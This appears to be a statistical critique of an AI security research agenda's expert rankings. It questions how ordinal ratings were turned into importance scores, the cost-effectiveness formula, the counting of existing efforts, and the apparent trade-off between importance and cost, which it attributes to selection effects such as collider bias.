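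Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, explain why this matters with a survey question about satisfaction. Researchers could relabel the answers 1 to 5 as A to E, or as 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, without losing information, because the original labels carried only an order. The numbers −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 are another such relabelling. Relabelling is harmless until someone takes an average, which depends on the distances between the labels. The same problem arises in medical trials that record outcomes as ordered categories. According to *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (2026), a treatment can seem to have a substantial effect under one set of scores and little or none under another.

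Plain averages are no safer, because the ordinary 1 to 5 scale also assumes that each step is the same size. According to *Custom scoring systems in ordinal data analysis* (2024), applied researchers almost always use equally spaced whole numbers, and few methodological studies mention that other values might suit the data better. Compared with that practice, the agenda's team deserves some credit for asking what the labels meant and for publishing both the conversion and the resulting scores.

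Statisticians have argued about such averages for nearly a century. Some defend them when a score combines answers to several related questions. Syiem and Velloso report much wider agreement that researchers shouldn't average answers to a single question, and the agenda's importance rating comes from a single question.

One project is certain to outrank another, whatever numbers are assigned to the ratings, if at every cut-off (a 5, a 4 or higher, a 3 or higher and so on) at least as large a share of its raters reach that level, with a larger share at one or more cut-offs. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance, and *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) describes it as both necessary and sufficient for ranking averages of ordinal answers. On the reconstructed ratings, the deterrence strategy dominates only one of the other nine projects, auditing protocols. Intelligence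 sharing dominates seven, all except the deterrence strategy and confidential computing, so its place near the top depends much less on how the ratings are converted to numbers.

This test is hard to pass. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that the conditions for ranking two groups' average happiness in this way are unlikely ever to hold, and that stretching the scale can reverse results from a standard statistical model. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, examine how seriously researchers should treat such reversals. The deterrence strategy loses first place even on the most ordinary scale, so its reversal can't be dismissed, as some might be, for needing a scale so strange that nobody would use it.

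*Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* recommends comparing medians, the middle ratings, for happiness data, which avoids having to choose numbers for the rating categories. Medians don't distinguish the ten projects here, because all of them have a median of 4. Syiem and Velloso recommend cumulative link models, which treat the ratings as ordered categories without assuming equal distances between them. A version of these models can also allow for differences between raters. The team could fit one to its full set of ratings, but readers can't do so from the published averages. The result still wouldn't show how many times as important one project is as another, which the cost-effectiveness calculation requires.

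### What five labels lose

Changing the number assigned to each rating can't recover information that the ratings never contained. If a participant gives two projects a 5, each counts for 100, even if she thinks one is twenty times as important as the other. This problem, called range compression, complicates the case for a steep scale, because if importance varies by orders of magnitude, it probably varies a lot among the projects that deserve a 5.

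A risk matrix is a table that turns a frequency label and a severity label into a priority. Cox (2008) found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. Some matrices rank the smaller risk higher. In an example of Cox's that Krisper repeats, one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. An American military standard would rate the first a medium risk and the second a high one, but the first machine leaks 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

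Cox's 10% doesn't apply to the agenda's importance score, because the score doesn't combine two labels, but his warning about labels is still relevant. Two people can agree about the facts and still choose different ratings because they understand the words differently. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po in which people interpreted verbal descriptions very differently even after receiving guidelines on what the words meant. The agenda's scoring guide may have reduced such differences, but probably didn't remove them.

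Some people are also less willing than others to use the ends of a scale. The same article cites an analysis by the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard in which 75% of responses on a five-point scale were 3s or 4s. JPT's *Risk management*, from a petroleum engineering journal, lists this centring bias among the known flaws of risk matrices. The bias has little effect on a plain average, but on the agenda's scale a project's score depends partly on how many bold people rated it. A cautious official who never gives 5s can add at most 10 points to a project's total, while a bolder colleague with the same opinions adds 100.

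Tying each label to something countable would help. Officials who compile the UK's national risk register score several kinds of harm from 0 to 5, and the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* gives example indicators for fatalities, casualties and economic cost. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked in *Expert Survey*, another survey of AI research priorities, to what extent $10 million could bring significant progress on each research area, which at least gave respondents the same sum to consider. A tenfold scale is also easier to defend when it measures money. According to the *risk assessment frames of reference* published by BCS, the British professional body for computing, tenfold bands are the most widely used scale for financial losses, although they put losses of $12,000 and $95,000 in the same band.

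An AI security project is harder to anchor, since nobody can count the thefts that a deterrence strategy would prevent. But the guide could have named a well-known project as an example of a 4 and asked participants to give a 5 only to projects about ten times as important. The question would then have defined how ratings convert to importance scores, and the researchers wouldn't have had to rely on their own interpretation of the labels.

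### How the agenda displays disagreement

An appendix to the agenda gives the scores in two ranking tables. A coloured cell beside each importance score shows how much the experts disagreed. White means that they all gave the same rating, and deeper pink means a wider spread. Full red stands for a standard deviation of 2, roughly what a panel split evenly between 1s and 5s would produce. Gekker and colleagues calculated the colours from the original 1 to 5 ratings.

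They chose colours to show disagreement because the standard deviation would confuse readers on either scale. On the converted scale, the step from a 4 to a 5 takes up 90 of the 110 points between the lowest and highest values. Their example is a panel of ten in which seven people give a 4 and three give a 5. Most people would call that mild disagreement, and the standard deviation on the original scale is only 0.48, but on the converted scale it is 43.5, more than the average of 37. Printing the original standard deviation beside the converted average would have mixed two scales, and a reader who saw "46.89" next to "1.12" might conclude that the experts almost completely agreed.

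The standard deviations for the 68 projects ran from 0.50 to 1.34 on the original scale and averaged 0.89, so every cell is a shade of pink between a quarter and two thirds of the way to red. Among the ten most important projects, the deterrence strategy has the deepest colour, with a standard deviation of 1.12, and it ranks first in the published ranking. Confidential computing has the palest, with 0.52, because everyone who rated it gave it a 4 or a 5. It would rank first among the ten if they were ordered by plain averages.

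Gekker and colleagues set aside the converted standard deviations because they depend mostly on the difference between a 5 and anything lower. So do the averages that determine the ranking. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings, but the colours can't show how much because they come from the original scale. A column listing the number of 5s beside the number of raters would show this. The deterrence strategy received four 5s from nine raters, and intelligence sharing received five from twelve.

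## How the cost-effectiveness score is calculated

Gekker and colleagues calculate each project's cost-effectiveness from its importance score, its effort score and the number of serious efforts that already exist:

cost-effectiveness score = importance score ÷ (effort score × (existing efforts + 1))

Suppose a project scores 30 for importance and 5 for effort, and two other groups are already working on it. Its cost-effectiveness score is 30 ÷ (5 × 3), or 2. If nobody else were working on it, the score would be 6.

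A rating of 1 converts to −10, so a project that enough people rated 1 can have a negative importance score. Among equally important projects with negative scores, the formula ranks harder ones above easier ones. With an importance score of −5, for example, an easy project whose denominator is 5 gets −1, while a hard one whose denominator is 50 gets −0.1. None of the leading projects has a negative importance score, so this flaw can only affect the bottom of the list.

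The effort score is the plain average of up to seven experts' estimates, with no adjustment for outliers. If six experts gave a project 2 for effort and a seventh gave it 16, its effort score would be 4 instead of 2, which would halve its cost-effectiveness score.

### How the team counted existing efforts

Two researchers looked for efforts from roughly the past five years in academic databases, preprints, conference proceedings, government and think-tank reports, company blogs, code repositories and general web searches. To count, an effort had to be aimed specifically at the project and be large enough to make substantial progress on it. Student work, hackathon demonstrations, conceptual papers without an implementation and passing mentions by organisations didn't qualify. Each researcher searched for all the projects separately, and then they resolved duplicates and disagreements together.

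Both tests leave room for judgement. For example, the Frontier Model Forum helps some leading AI companies coordinate, but Gekker and colleagues see gaps in its membership and its depth on security. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether to count it as an existing information-sharing effort.

A single decision of this kind can change the order at the top of the list. The AI security resource hub, which ranks first with a score of 2.29, would link to existing collections such as MITRE ATLAS, a public database of threats to AI systems. If the researchers found no existing hubs, counting one such collection as a hub would lower the score to 1.15 and move the resource hub to third. If they had already counted one, counting a second would lower the score to 1.53 and move it to second.

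The team also asked informally about unpublished work, but acknowledges that the counts may miss confidential projects in companies and governments. A missed project distorts the score most when there are few others. Missing one project would make the score twice as high as it should be if the researchers had found no others, but only 10% too high if they had found nine.

### The eleven highest scores

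Dividing a project's importance score by its cost-effectiveness score gives the denominator of the formula, effort × (existing efforts + 1). The table lists this value, calculated from the published scores, as the implied cost. It has no unit, so it is useful only for comparing projects.

| Rank | Project | Importance score | Cost-effectiveness score | Implied cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI security resource hub | 8.75 | 2.29 | 3.8 |
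| 2 | Audit protocols | 36.83 | 1.74 | 21.2 |
| 3 | Red-teaming specifications | 18.00 | 1.27 | 14.2 |
| 4 | Incident response playbooks | 11.50 | 1.00 | 11.5 |
| 5 | Risk management framework for agents | 33.14 | 0.84 | 39.5 |
| 6 | Threat modelling of AI as an attacker | 29.13 | 0.65 | 44.8 |
| 7 | Incident-reporting protocols | 32.50 | 0.59 | 55.1 |
| 8 | AI security standards | 32.50 | 0.54 | 60.2 |
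| 9 | Implications analysis | 13.18 | 0.53 | 24.9 |
| 10 | Standard taxonomy | 15.20 | 0.51 | 29.8 |
| 11 | Background checks | 24.20 | 0.48 | 50.4 |

Implications analysis means working out how new AI capabilities for cyberattacks would affect society. Threat modelling here means studying how an AI system could attack the computers it runs on. That project is rated more than three times as important as the hub, but its implied cost is almost twelve times as high.

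The published cost-effectiveness top ten leaves out audit protocols, which were already on the importance list. But the risk management framework for agents is on both lists, and the methods appendix doesn't explain why the two projects were treated differently. The chapter on audit protocols is labeled "Importance #7" and gives no cost-effectiveness rank, so someone who reads only that chapter won't learn that the project scored well on cost-effectiveness. Irregular's announcement of the agenda names assessment protocols among the most cost-effective priorities, which agrees with the raw scores but not with the published list.

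The appendix also ranks the risk management framework inconsistently, putting it in the top ten for importance in one passage and eleventh in a later one. The scores and the final total of eighteen projects both support the later passage. The two raw top-ten lists contain nineteen different projects, because only audit protocols appear in both. Merging the three information-sharing projects into one leaves seventeen, and adding background checks makes eighteen.

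The implied cost of incident response, 11.5, is surprisingly low, since Gekker and colleagues write that "numerous efforts" to improve it already exist. To give that cost, the project's effort score would have to be 2.3 if the researchers had counted just four of these efforts, or 1.15 if they had counted nine. Either they thought very few of the efforts were large enough to count, or the raters thought playbooks were very easy to produce.

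### How much depends on a single 5

The hub's importance score of 8.75 would result if twelve raters gave it one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. Those ratings convert to a total of 100 + 10 + 5 + 0 − 10 = 105, which is 8.75 when divided by 12. They also match both standard deviations the team published for the hub.

If the person who gave the 5 had given a 4, the total would be 15 and the importance score would be 1.25. Dividing that score by the same implied cost gives a cost-effectiveness score of 0.33. The other ten projects in the table would all score higher, so the hub would fall from first place to eleventh at best.

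The scores for incident response, implications analysis and the taxonomy also appear to depend on a single rating of 5 each. The next table compares them with two projects that received more 5s. It again works back from the published scores to the ratings, and keeps every implied cost unchanged. The last column replaces the converted ratings with plain averages on the 1 to 5 scale.

| Project | Number of 5s | Published score | Score if one 5 had been a 4 | Score using plain averages |
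|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource hub | 1 of 12 | 2.29 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Audit protocols | 4 of 12 | 1.74 | 1.39 | 0.18 |
| Red-teaming specifications | 2 of 13 | 1.27 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Incident response playbooks | 1 of 12 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Implications analysis | 1 of 11 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Standard taxonomy | 1 of 10 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Any of the four projects with only one rating of 5 would have missed the top ten if one person had rated it slightly lower, but audit protocols would still have ranked second.

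With plain averages, the hub still leads the eleven projects, and by a wider margin. Its average of 2.75 is the lowest of the eleven, but the highest is only 4.00, while implied cost varies nearly sixteenfold. Because the score divides the average by implied cost, the ranking is almost exactly the order of implied cost, cheapest first. Changing the hub's one 5 to a 4 would only lower its score from 0.72 to 0.70.

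The hub can therefore rank first on the agenda's scale because one person thinks it is vital, or on the plain scale because it is cheap. So distrusting the steep conversion is not enough reason to dismiss the hub's first place. But someone who accepts the conversion, and with it the idea that projects differ hugely in importance, should worry that one person's opinion decides where the hub ranks.

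The plain-scale comparison covers only these eleven projects, so a project whose score wasn't published might rank above the hub on that scale. For example, a project that everyone rated 3 for importance would have an importance score of 1. If its implied cost were 3, it would score 0.33 under the published method, too low for the top eleven, but 1.00 with plain averages, well above the hub's 0.72.

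### What the "+1" assumes

Gekker and colleagues add 1 to the count of existing efforts for a new project that somebody might start, which they call a counterfactual adjustment. They don't know how much each effort contributes, so they divide the value equally among them. With three existing efforts, the new project is credited with a quarter of the value. This is an average share, but a counterfactual comparison needs the marginal value, which is how much the new project would add.

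Suppose a project would be worth 12 units when complete. The table compares the formula's estimate with the real gain in two invented cases. In the first, each effort closes half of the remaining gap, so returns diminish. In the second, each effort is an organisation joining an information-sharing network, where every member can learn from every other and each one-way link is worth 1 unit.

| New effort | Formula's estimate | Gain with diminishing returns | Gain in the sharing network |
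|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Second | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0.75 | 6 |

In the first case, the formula gives twice the real gain for the first effort and four times for the fourth. It overestimates the gain more for crowded projects, which the adjustment is meant to penalise. In the network, the formula's estimate falls from 12 for the first member to 3 for the fourth, while the real gain rises from 0 to 6. A funder who followed the formula would support the first member, who has nobody to share with, and turn away the fourth.

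The "+1" has a better defence than the one the team gives. If the first effort adds 12 units of value, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 3, the formula's estimate equals the marginal value every time. Gains that shrink in this way roughly follow the logarithmic pattern that 80,000 Hours expects. But the four efforts add up to 25 units, so the importance score would have to measure the value of the first serious effort, not the value of solving the whole problem. The question that Gekker and colleagues describe, how significant a priority is for advancing AI security, sounds more like the value of solving the whole problem.

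Equal shares also ignore the size of each effort. Suppose each effort's share of the 12 units is proportional to the number of people working on it. If three existing efforts have one person each and a new one has nine, the new effort produces 9 units. If the three existing efforts have eleven people in total and the new one has one, the new effort produces 1 unit. The formula gives 3 in both cases. The researchers' minimum size for an existing effort excludes the smallest ones, but a government programme and a small nonprofit still count equally if both meet it.

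Another problem is that the formula divides the value among the teams but not the work. If four teams split a project, each would produce a quarter of the value with about a quarter of the effort, so each would be as cost-effective as one team working alone. Dividing only the value makes sense if every team does the whole job separately, as may be the case with four rival glossaries. It doesn't make sense for secure code generation, where one group might build a test set and another might use it to train a model.

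A panel could also estimate marginal value directly, by answering a question like the $10 million one in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. Experts who know that an area is already crowded, or that it lacks a shared dataset, can account for that in their answers. But different experts may picture different amounts of existing work, whereas a published count would give them all the same starting point.

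### Audit protocols after the 2026 laws

Demand for AI audits rose sharply in 2026. Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), the audit duty applies to developers that build the most advanced models and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. It begins on January 1, 2028. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

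These auditors will examine security, among other things. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, each developer's published safety framework has to cover cybersecurity, along with catastrophic risks, internal governance and the company's own use of its models. An earlier version of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly defined such a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. Auditors will need a way to tell whether a company has carried out the protections in its framework.

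California took a voluntary approach in September. According to Senator McNerney's office, Senate Bill 813 sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems under the direction of the state's Government Operations Agency, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it together with Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

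Laws like these can both raise and lower the score for audit protocols. They make good protocols more useful, so a new panel would probably rate the project as more important. They also give auditing firms and verification organisations a reason to write protocols, and each serious new effort lowers the score. If the researchers had found two existing efforts, for example, a third would reduce the score from 1.74 to 1.31. To offset that, the importance score would have to rise by a third, from 36.83 to about 49, which would happen if two of the twelve raters changed a 4 to a 5. If the researchers had found no existing efforts, a single new one would halve the score, and at least five raters would have to change their ratings to a 5 to offset it.

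The value of another protocol will depend on what the earlier ones cover and when it becomes available. A sound protocol that auditors can test in 2027 could shape the first required audits in Illinois. A fifth general-purpose protocol in 2029 might only make it harder to compare different companies' audits.

Some auditing work becomes more valuable as the number of protocols grows. For example, Gekker and colleagues suggest studying whether protocols find real weaknesses, whether different assessors reach the same results, and whether companies that score well have fewer incidents. But this research belongs to the same priority, so the formula rates it as less cost-effective with each new protocol.

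### Missing data

Neither the agenda nor Irregular's announcement includes the rubric that the effort raters used, the effort scores or the counts of existing efforts. Gekker and colleagues write that one of their tables gives the spread of ratings for each project, but the table lists only twenty of the 68. Neither document gives the names and scores of the other 48.

If the team followed its own formula, the raters can't have scored effort in plain whole numbers, such as 1 to 5. The published figures imply a cost for the hub of between 3.81 and 3.83, allowing for rounding. The average of seven or fewer whole numbers, multiplied by any whole number of efforts, can't fall in that range.

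The effort scale must also have been wide. Confidential computing has an importance score of 42.73 and a cost-effectiveness score of 0.02, so its implied cost is roughly 2,100, or at least 1,700 allowing for rounding. If the scale had stopped at 5, the researchers would have needed to find more than 300 serious efforts on confidential computing alone. An estimate in person-years would fit the figures better, as would a steep conversion like the one the team used for importance, but the appendix doesn't describe either.

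Because of these gaps, readers cannot check one of the paper's claims. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their counts may be too low, but write that existing efforts "had the least influence among the three factors" in the overall prioritisation. Importance plausibly had the most influence, since it affects both lists. Effort and existing efforts affect only the cost-effectiveness list, and doubling either the effort score or one plus the number of existing efforts halves the result. Which of these two mattered more therefore depends only on how widely each varied.

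Among the twenty published projects, confidential computing's implied cost is about 560 times the hub's, while the highest importance score is only about five times the lowest. Existing efforts would account for less than a fivefold difference in cost only if effort scores differed by a factor of about a hundred, which is plausible if raters estimated person-years. If the effort scale allowed only a tenfold difference, existing efforts would have to account for a factor of more than forty and would matter far more than importance. The 48 unpublished projects could change the comparison, because importance probably varies more among them.

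A spreadsheet with three numbers for each of the 68 projects would settle the question and let readers update the list. For example, an auditor who knew of two protocols the researchers had missed could correct the count and recalculate the score. Without the spreadsheet, she would have to guess how much to lower it.

### Why the highest scores are probably too high

When many projects are ranked by uncertain estimates, the top one tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten projects are all worth exactly 1, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 1.5. There is a 98% chance that at least one project is estimated at 1.5. That project goes to the top of the list, and whoever funds it gets a third less value than estimated. With 68 projects, the chance that some are overestimated is even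 higher.

Dividing by an uncertain estimate makes the problem worse. Suppose a project has an importance of 12 and a true effort of 4, and so a true cost-effectiveness of 3. If the raters are equally likely to put the effort at 2 or at 6, they are right on average, but the resulting scores of 6 and 2 average 4, which is a third too high. This happens because underestimating the effort by 2 raises the score more than overestimating it by 2 lowers it. Projects whose effort the raters underestimated, or whose efforts they undercounted, therefore tend to rise to the top of the list.

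All three kinds of error could have raised the hub's score. One person may have been unusually keen on it, the researchers may have missed similar collections, and the effort raters may have pictured something small. The raters scored a hub, such as a public code repository, that would include material on defending against nation-states. Gekker and colleagues recommend starting with a light version run by one or a few curators, with training courses and thorough testing of tools as optional additions. The importance raters could have pictured the fuller version while the effort raters, interviewed separately, pictured the lighter one. If the hub's true effort were a third higher than its effort score, it would rank below audit protocols.

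Analysts usually correct for the curse by moving each estimate towards the average, and they move less reliable estimates further, so the hub should lose more than audit protocols. Based on the spread of the twelve ratings, the rough margin of error is 8.4 points on the hub's importance score of 8.75, and 13.5 points on audit protocols' score of 36.83. The hub's margin is almost as large as its score, even without counting uncertainty about effort or existing work. The team could reduce these errors most easily by asking a new panel to rate only the top twenty projects again. Scores that were high by luck would tend to fall the second time.

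## How far the two rankings diverge and what drives the gap

Gekker and colleagues publish both scores for only 20 of the 68 projects: the ten most important and the eleven most cost-effective, with audit protocols appearing in both groups. The table lists them in order of importance. Tied projects each get the average of their ranks. The implied cost is again the importance score divided by the cost-effectiveness score.

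| Project | Importance score | Importance rank | Cost-effectiveness score | Cost-effectiveness rank | Implied cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 1 | 0.18 | 12 | 260 |
| Intelligence sharing with AI labs | 46.75 | 2 | 0.14 | 14 | 330 |
| Permission frameworks for agents | 46.00 | 3 | 0.03 | 18 | 1,500 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 4 | 0.02 | 20 | 2,100 |
| Secure code generation | 41.00 | 5 | 0.12 | 15 | 340 |
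| Public-private partnerships | 38.50 | 6 | 0.17 | 13 | 230 |
| Organisations for sharing information | 37.89 | 7 | 0.08 | 16 | 470 |
| Audit protocols | 36.83 | 8 | 1.74 | 2 | 21.2 |
| Tamper-resistant hardware for weights | 35.54 | 9 | 0.03 | 18 | 1,200 |
| Formal verification | 35.20 | 10 | 0.03 | 18 | 1,200 |
| Risk management framework for agents | 33.14 | 11 | 0.84 | 5 | 39.5 |
| Incident-reporting protocols | 32.50 | 12.5 | 0.59 | 7 | 55.1 |
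| AI security standards | 32.50 | 12.5 | 0.54 | 8 | 60.2 |
| Threat modelling of AI as an attacker | 29.13 | 14 | 0.65 | 6 | 44.8 |
| Background checks | 24.20 | 15 | 0.48 | 11 | 50.4 |
| Red-teaming specifications | 18.00 | 16 | 1.27 | 3 | 14.2 |
| Standard taxonomy | 15.20 | 17 | 0.51 | 10 | 29.8 |
| Implications analysis | 13.18 | 18 | 0.53 | 9 | 24.9 |
| Incident response playbooks | 11.50 | 19 | 1.00 | 4 | 11.5 |
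| Resource hub | 8.75 | 20 | 2.29 | 1 | 3.8 |

The ranks count only these 20 projects. The top eleven on each measure hold the same places among all 68, but the 48 unpublished projects could rank anywhere below them. The deterrence strategy, for example, is twelfth here on cost-effectiveness but could be anywhere from twelfth to sixtieth on the full list.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n projects, the formula is:

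rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences in the table add up to 2,208.5, so the rank correlation is 1 − 13,251 ÷ 7,980, or −0.66. Taken at face value, this is a strong conflict, because it means that more important projects tend to yield less for the effort.

### A correlation that selection can produce

These 20 projects are in the table because each ranked near the top on at least one measure. This selection rule creates a negative correlation even between unrelated measures.

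If there are nine projects, one for each combination of low, medium and high importance with low, medium and high cost-effectiveness, the correlation between the two measures is zero. If only the projects that are high on at least one measure are published, five remain: one high on both, two high only on importance, and two high only on cost-effectiveness. The rank correlation among these five is −0.63, because any published project that isn't high on importance must be high on cost-effectiveness.

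Statisticians call this collider bias, or Berkson's paradox, and it can mislead whole fields of research. In studies of elite performers, things that help early in a career often seem to stop helping, or even to do harm, among world-class adults. Researchers commonly conclude that what leads to excellence changes near the top. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint, uses simulations and career data from chess and athletics to show that the pattern can also come from studying only people who succeeded.

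*Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* explains that researchers can estimate the size of the bias if they know how the sample was selected. Medical researchers often have to guess why some people ended up in a sample, but the agenda's selection rule is public, so the calculation is easy. Suppose importance and cost-effectiveness were unrelated across the 68 projects, and the team published the top ten on importance and the top eleven on cost-effectiveness, with one project in both groups. Ranked within the published 20, the nine projects chosen only for importance would average 5.5 on importance and 16 on cost-effectiveness, while the ten chosen only for cost-effectiveness would average 15.5 and 6. The expected rank correlation among the 20 would be −0.68, and the observed correlation would usually fall within about 0.1 of that. The actual correlation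 is −0.66, almost exactly what this rule would produce from two unrelated measures.

The trade-off also disappears within each group. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.20 among the ten most important projects and −0.02 among the eleven most cost-effective. Choosing projects by one measure alone narrows the range of scores, which makes a real trade-off harder to see, but it doesn't create a false one. With ten or eleven projects, only a strong relationship would stand out.

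The −0.66 correlation could change completely if the 48 unpublished projects were included. A project with an importance score of 30 and an implied cost of 100 would have a cost-effectiveness score of 0.30. It would be more important than the hub and more cost-effective than the deterrence strategy, but its scores would be unpublished because it would miss the top eleven on both measures. Many other unpublished projects probably score poorly on both measures, which would also push the full correlation upwards. In the extreme case, where all 48 rank below the published 20 on both measures and in the same order on each, the correlation across all 68 would be +0.96, with every score in the table unchanged. That case is far-fetched, but it shows that the −0.66 is weak evidence about the full list.

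### How much overlap to expect

Another way to compare the rankings is to count the items their top tens share. *Testing Interestingness Measures in Practice* (2016) points out that Spearman's correlation treats all places alike, while counting the overlap between the top few suits a reader who looks no further. Most readers of the agenda probably won't look past the top few.

The top tens by raw score share one project, audit protocols. If the two lists were unrelated, each of the ten most important projects would have a 10 in 68 chance of also being among the ten most cost-effective, so the expected overlap would be 100 ÷ 68, or about 1.5 projects. The chance of no overlap would be 18% and the chance of exactly one shared project 37%, so an overlap of one or none would happen 55% of the time by luck.

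In one passage, Gekker and colleagues count the risk management framework for agents as a second overlap, although it ranks eleventh on importance. Whether there are one or two overlaps hardly matters, since two lists drawn at random would share two or more projects 45% of the time. A single rater could also have changed which projects the lists share, or how many. If one of the four people who rated audit protocols 5 had chosen 4, the project would have left the importance top ten, and the risk framework would have moved up to tenth and replaced it as the one overlap. If one person had rated the risk framework, AI security standards or incident reporting 5 instead of 4, that project would have joined audit protocols on both lists.

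An overlap is hard to interpret without a baseline of this kind. *From Benchmarks to the Bench* (Qiu, Xu and Wang, 2026) compared computer models that predict which proteins a drug acts on. For one pair of models, the two top-ten lists for a given drug shared 3.74 proteins on average. When the team randomly reassigned one model's lists to other drugs, the average was 3.75. The two models favoured many of the same proteins whatever the drug. A reader who saw only the first figure could mistake it for agreement about individual drugs. With the agenda, a reader could make the opposite mistake and take a small overlap as evidence of conflict when chance would produce it too.

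### Cost varies far more than importance

The cost-effectiveness ranking depends more on implied cost than on importance. Among the 20 projects, implied cost varies about 560-fold, or at least 440-fold if rounding is as unfavourable as possible, while importance varies only about fivefold. The published scores don't show that more important projects tend to be less cost-effective.

Logarithms make the two spreads comparable, because they turn the division into a subtraction:

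log(cost-effectiveness) = log(importance) − log(implied cost)

Importance varies by a factor of about 5 and implied cost by a factor of about 500, so differences in cost far outweigh differences in importance. For example, the deterrence strategy is 5.4 times as important as the resource hub but has 68 times the implied cost, which makes it about a thirteenth as cost-effective.

Sorting the 20 projects from cheapest to most expensive almost reproduces the cost-effectiveness ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The biggest differences are for implications analysis and the taxonomy, which are the fifth and sixth cheapest but rank ninth and tenth on cost-effectiveness because they are among the least important of the published projects.

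Selection also has some effect here, because an unimportant project could only get into the table by being very cheap. Importance probably matters more to the order of all 68 projects, since a project with an importance score near zero can't be cost-effective at any realistic cost.

### Why the important projects look so expensive

Nine of the ten most important projects have implied costs above 200, while the other ten in the table are all at about 60 or less. Important work may be harder. It may also be more crowded, which would raise its implied cost because the formula multiplies effort by the number of existing projects plus one. Or the gap may come from the scales, if the effort scale allowed much larger differences than the importance scale did.

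In the table, more important projects tend to have higher implied costs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The selection rule inflates this figure too, because projects that are both unimportant and expensive never get published. A fairer comparison would include all 68 projects. Of the ten most important, one has an implied cost below 100. Of the other 58, at least ten do, and possibly all of them. The difference between the two groups could therefore be anywhere from small to very large.

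The small overlap is weak evidence in the same direction. Importance is the numerator of the cost-effectiveness score, so if cost were unrelated to importance, the most important projects would tend to score higher on cost-effectiveness, and more than 1.5 of them would probably reach both lists, but only one did. Better evidence comes from people who saw all the scores. Gekker and colleagues write that many of the most important priorities ranked among the most costly and complex, and Irregular describes many of them as among the hardest to execute. Both descriptions are about effort rather than crowding, but neither includes a figure.

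Crowding can't account for the most extreme costs. If permission frameworks took no more effort than the resource hub, the researchers would have had to find more than 340 existing efforts to reach the published score, but Gekker and colleagues call the development of such frameworks "relatively nascent". Even with nine existing efforts, the frameworks' effort score would have to be at least 131, more than 30 times the hub's highest possible effort score.

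For secure code generation, crowding could matter much more. The agenda advises newcomers to survey existing benchmarks and commercial tools, and suggests that small teams could make progress quickly. The area's implied cost of about 340 could come from an effort score of 21 with fifteen existing efforts, or from an effort score of 170 with one, and the published figures aren't enough to distinguish the two cases. For someone choosing a project, fifteen existing efforts are a reason to look for a gap the others have left, while a very high effort score is a reason to find partners or a larger budget.

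The scales could account for part of the gap even if every rater judged well. The leading importance scores are close together, while the effort scale evidently allowed much larger differences. If raters estimated a real quantity such as person-years, those differences belong in the calculation. But if they chose labels that the team then converted to numbers, the conversion may have determined how much effort affects the cost-effectiveness ranking.

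Shrinking the cost differences shows which projects keep their places. One way to do this is to divide each importance score by the square root of implied cost, so that a project 100 times as expensive is penalised only tenfold. This gives the same ranking as multiplying importance by cost-effectiveness. Audit protocols then rank first, the risk management framework second, red-teaming specifications third and the hub fourth. If the cost differences shrink further, until costs and importance scores are equally spread out on a logarithmic scale, the first two places stay the same, but the deterrence strategy rises to sixth of the 20 and the hub falls into the lower half.

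The hub therefore ranks first only if cost differences are given their full weight. Readers would need the unpublished effort rubric to judge whether that weight is justified. The separate effort scores and counts of existing work would show whether the ten most important projects take more effort than the other 58, have more existing work, or both.

### Projects that do well on both measures

Audit protocols and the risk management framework for agents hold the top two places in both versions of that test. The unpublished projects could not displace them, whatever their scores, because they all rank lower on both measures.

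For all but three of the 68 projects, another project scores higher on both importance and cost-effectiveness. The exceptions are the deterrence strategy, audit protocols and the resource hub. The deterrence strategy beats every other expensive project on both measures, and audit protocols beat all the remaining projects except the hub. Only audit protocols beat the risk framework on both. Someone who trusts the scores but can't decide how much weight to give each measure can therefore start with audit protocols. The deterrence strategy scores about a quarter higher than audit protocols on importance but about 90% lower on cost-effectiveness. The hub scores about a third higher than audit protocols on cost-effectiveness but about three quarters lower on importance.

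Single ratings are still uncertain, and the scores may not cover everything in the corresponding chapters. The experts rated the task of developing protocols for auditing AI companies and systems, but the chapter on audits also proposes government teams that would attack AI companies' defences, perhaps almost continuously. It cites American nuclear regulation as a model, with two or more inspectors working full-time at every operating reactor site. It also proposes automated tools, some of which may need years of research. An implied cost of 21 seems implausibly low for all of this work.

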